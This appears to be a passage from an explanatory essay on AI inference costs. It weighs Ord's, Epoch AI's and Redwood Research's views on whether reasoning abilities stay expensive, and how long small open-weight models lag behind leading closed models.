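None of this establishes how the price of a finished task has changed. The August version of Zhu's paper reported a result per task, but Zhu withdrew it in November. Artificial Analysis had measured the number of tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. In the revision, the data are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task.

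Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, effort setting and token limit for each level of performance. Zhu's data on tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data, so they can't confirm or contradict the estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes raw price trends, which range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly to cheaper hardware, sellers' pricing decisions, longer training and distillation.

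### Do new abilities stay expensive to use?

Ord found that reasoning models owe their gains mainly to longer answers. If that is right, a small model can acquire the same abilities only by writing long answers too. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it must pay for every long answer. In his view, this makes the shift to reasoning models a lasting economic burden.

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the burden is temporary. It agreed that a new ability often needs long answers at first and can be expensive, but estimated very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls fivefold to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

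Epoch AI gives several reasons. Smaller models catch up with earlier large ones, partly through distillation. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of each token.

Its main example comes from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

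This supports the claim about cost, but it isn't an example of an ability reaching a smaller model. Token use fell almost ninefold and the cost only threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. OpenAI sold o4-mini as the smaller model of its series, while GPT-5.2 was a flagship. The saving probably came from a larger model using far fewer tokens.

Epoch AI also cautions that some models may be too small to be strong general-purpose agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models seem to break down more easily outside familiar tasks, and benchmarks may hide this. The fall in cost could therefore slow down, or be slower in ordinary use than in tests.

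The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. This length has grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that these results leave out the cost of the work. He found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was also rising exponentially.

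Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the cost of an agent with the cost of a human doing the same task. That ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every three months.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a longer task naturally takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. Extra computation explains an improvement only if the model's cost rises relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. By that definition, most recent progress on long tasks did not depend on spending more per unit of work. More of that progress could therefore reach smaller models, though the comparison doesn't test any small models directly.

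Longer answers can still limit what people gain from a published model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important if test-time compute during deployment grows quickly. Anyone can download the parameters, but each user still has to pay for the computation.

### How long the delay lasts

Since January 2026, Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months between the best closed models and open-weight ones. That lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Secrecy about reasoning training delayed followers for about as long, since DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1.

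Laboratories behind the leaders can match an older leading model with less training compute than it used. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4. It scores 146 on the index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, although long reasoning accounts for part of its lead.

But the open-weight models that follow the leaders most closely are large themselves. Kimi K2.5 would need about 500 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. Models that can run on a single gaming card take longer to catch up. Qwen3.5 35B A3B reached 144.9 in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which both score about 147. The delay is therefore at least ten months by this measure, near the upper end of the range that Epoch AI found for such models in 2025.

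The delay could grow. Anthropic's spending on computation is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Although that spending doesn't make past levels of quality harder to reach, developers of open-weight models could find it too expensive to keep training large models and giving them away. Some of the best large models would then no longer be available for training small ones.

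Transfer would stop altogether only if followers never rediscovered a secret method, or if an ability needed more parameters than a small model has. The short lag on public benchmarks gives little sign of such a secret, although it can't reveal abilities that those benchmarks don't test. There is stronger evidence that size limits what small models can do, at least for rare facts. That limit would remain even if laboratories put all their effort into small models.
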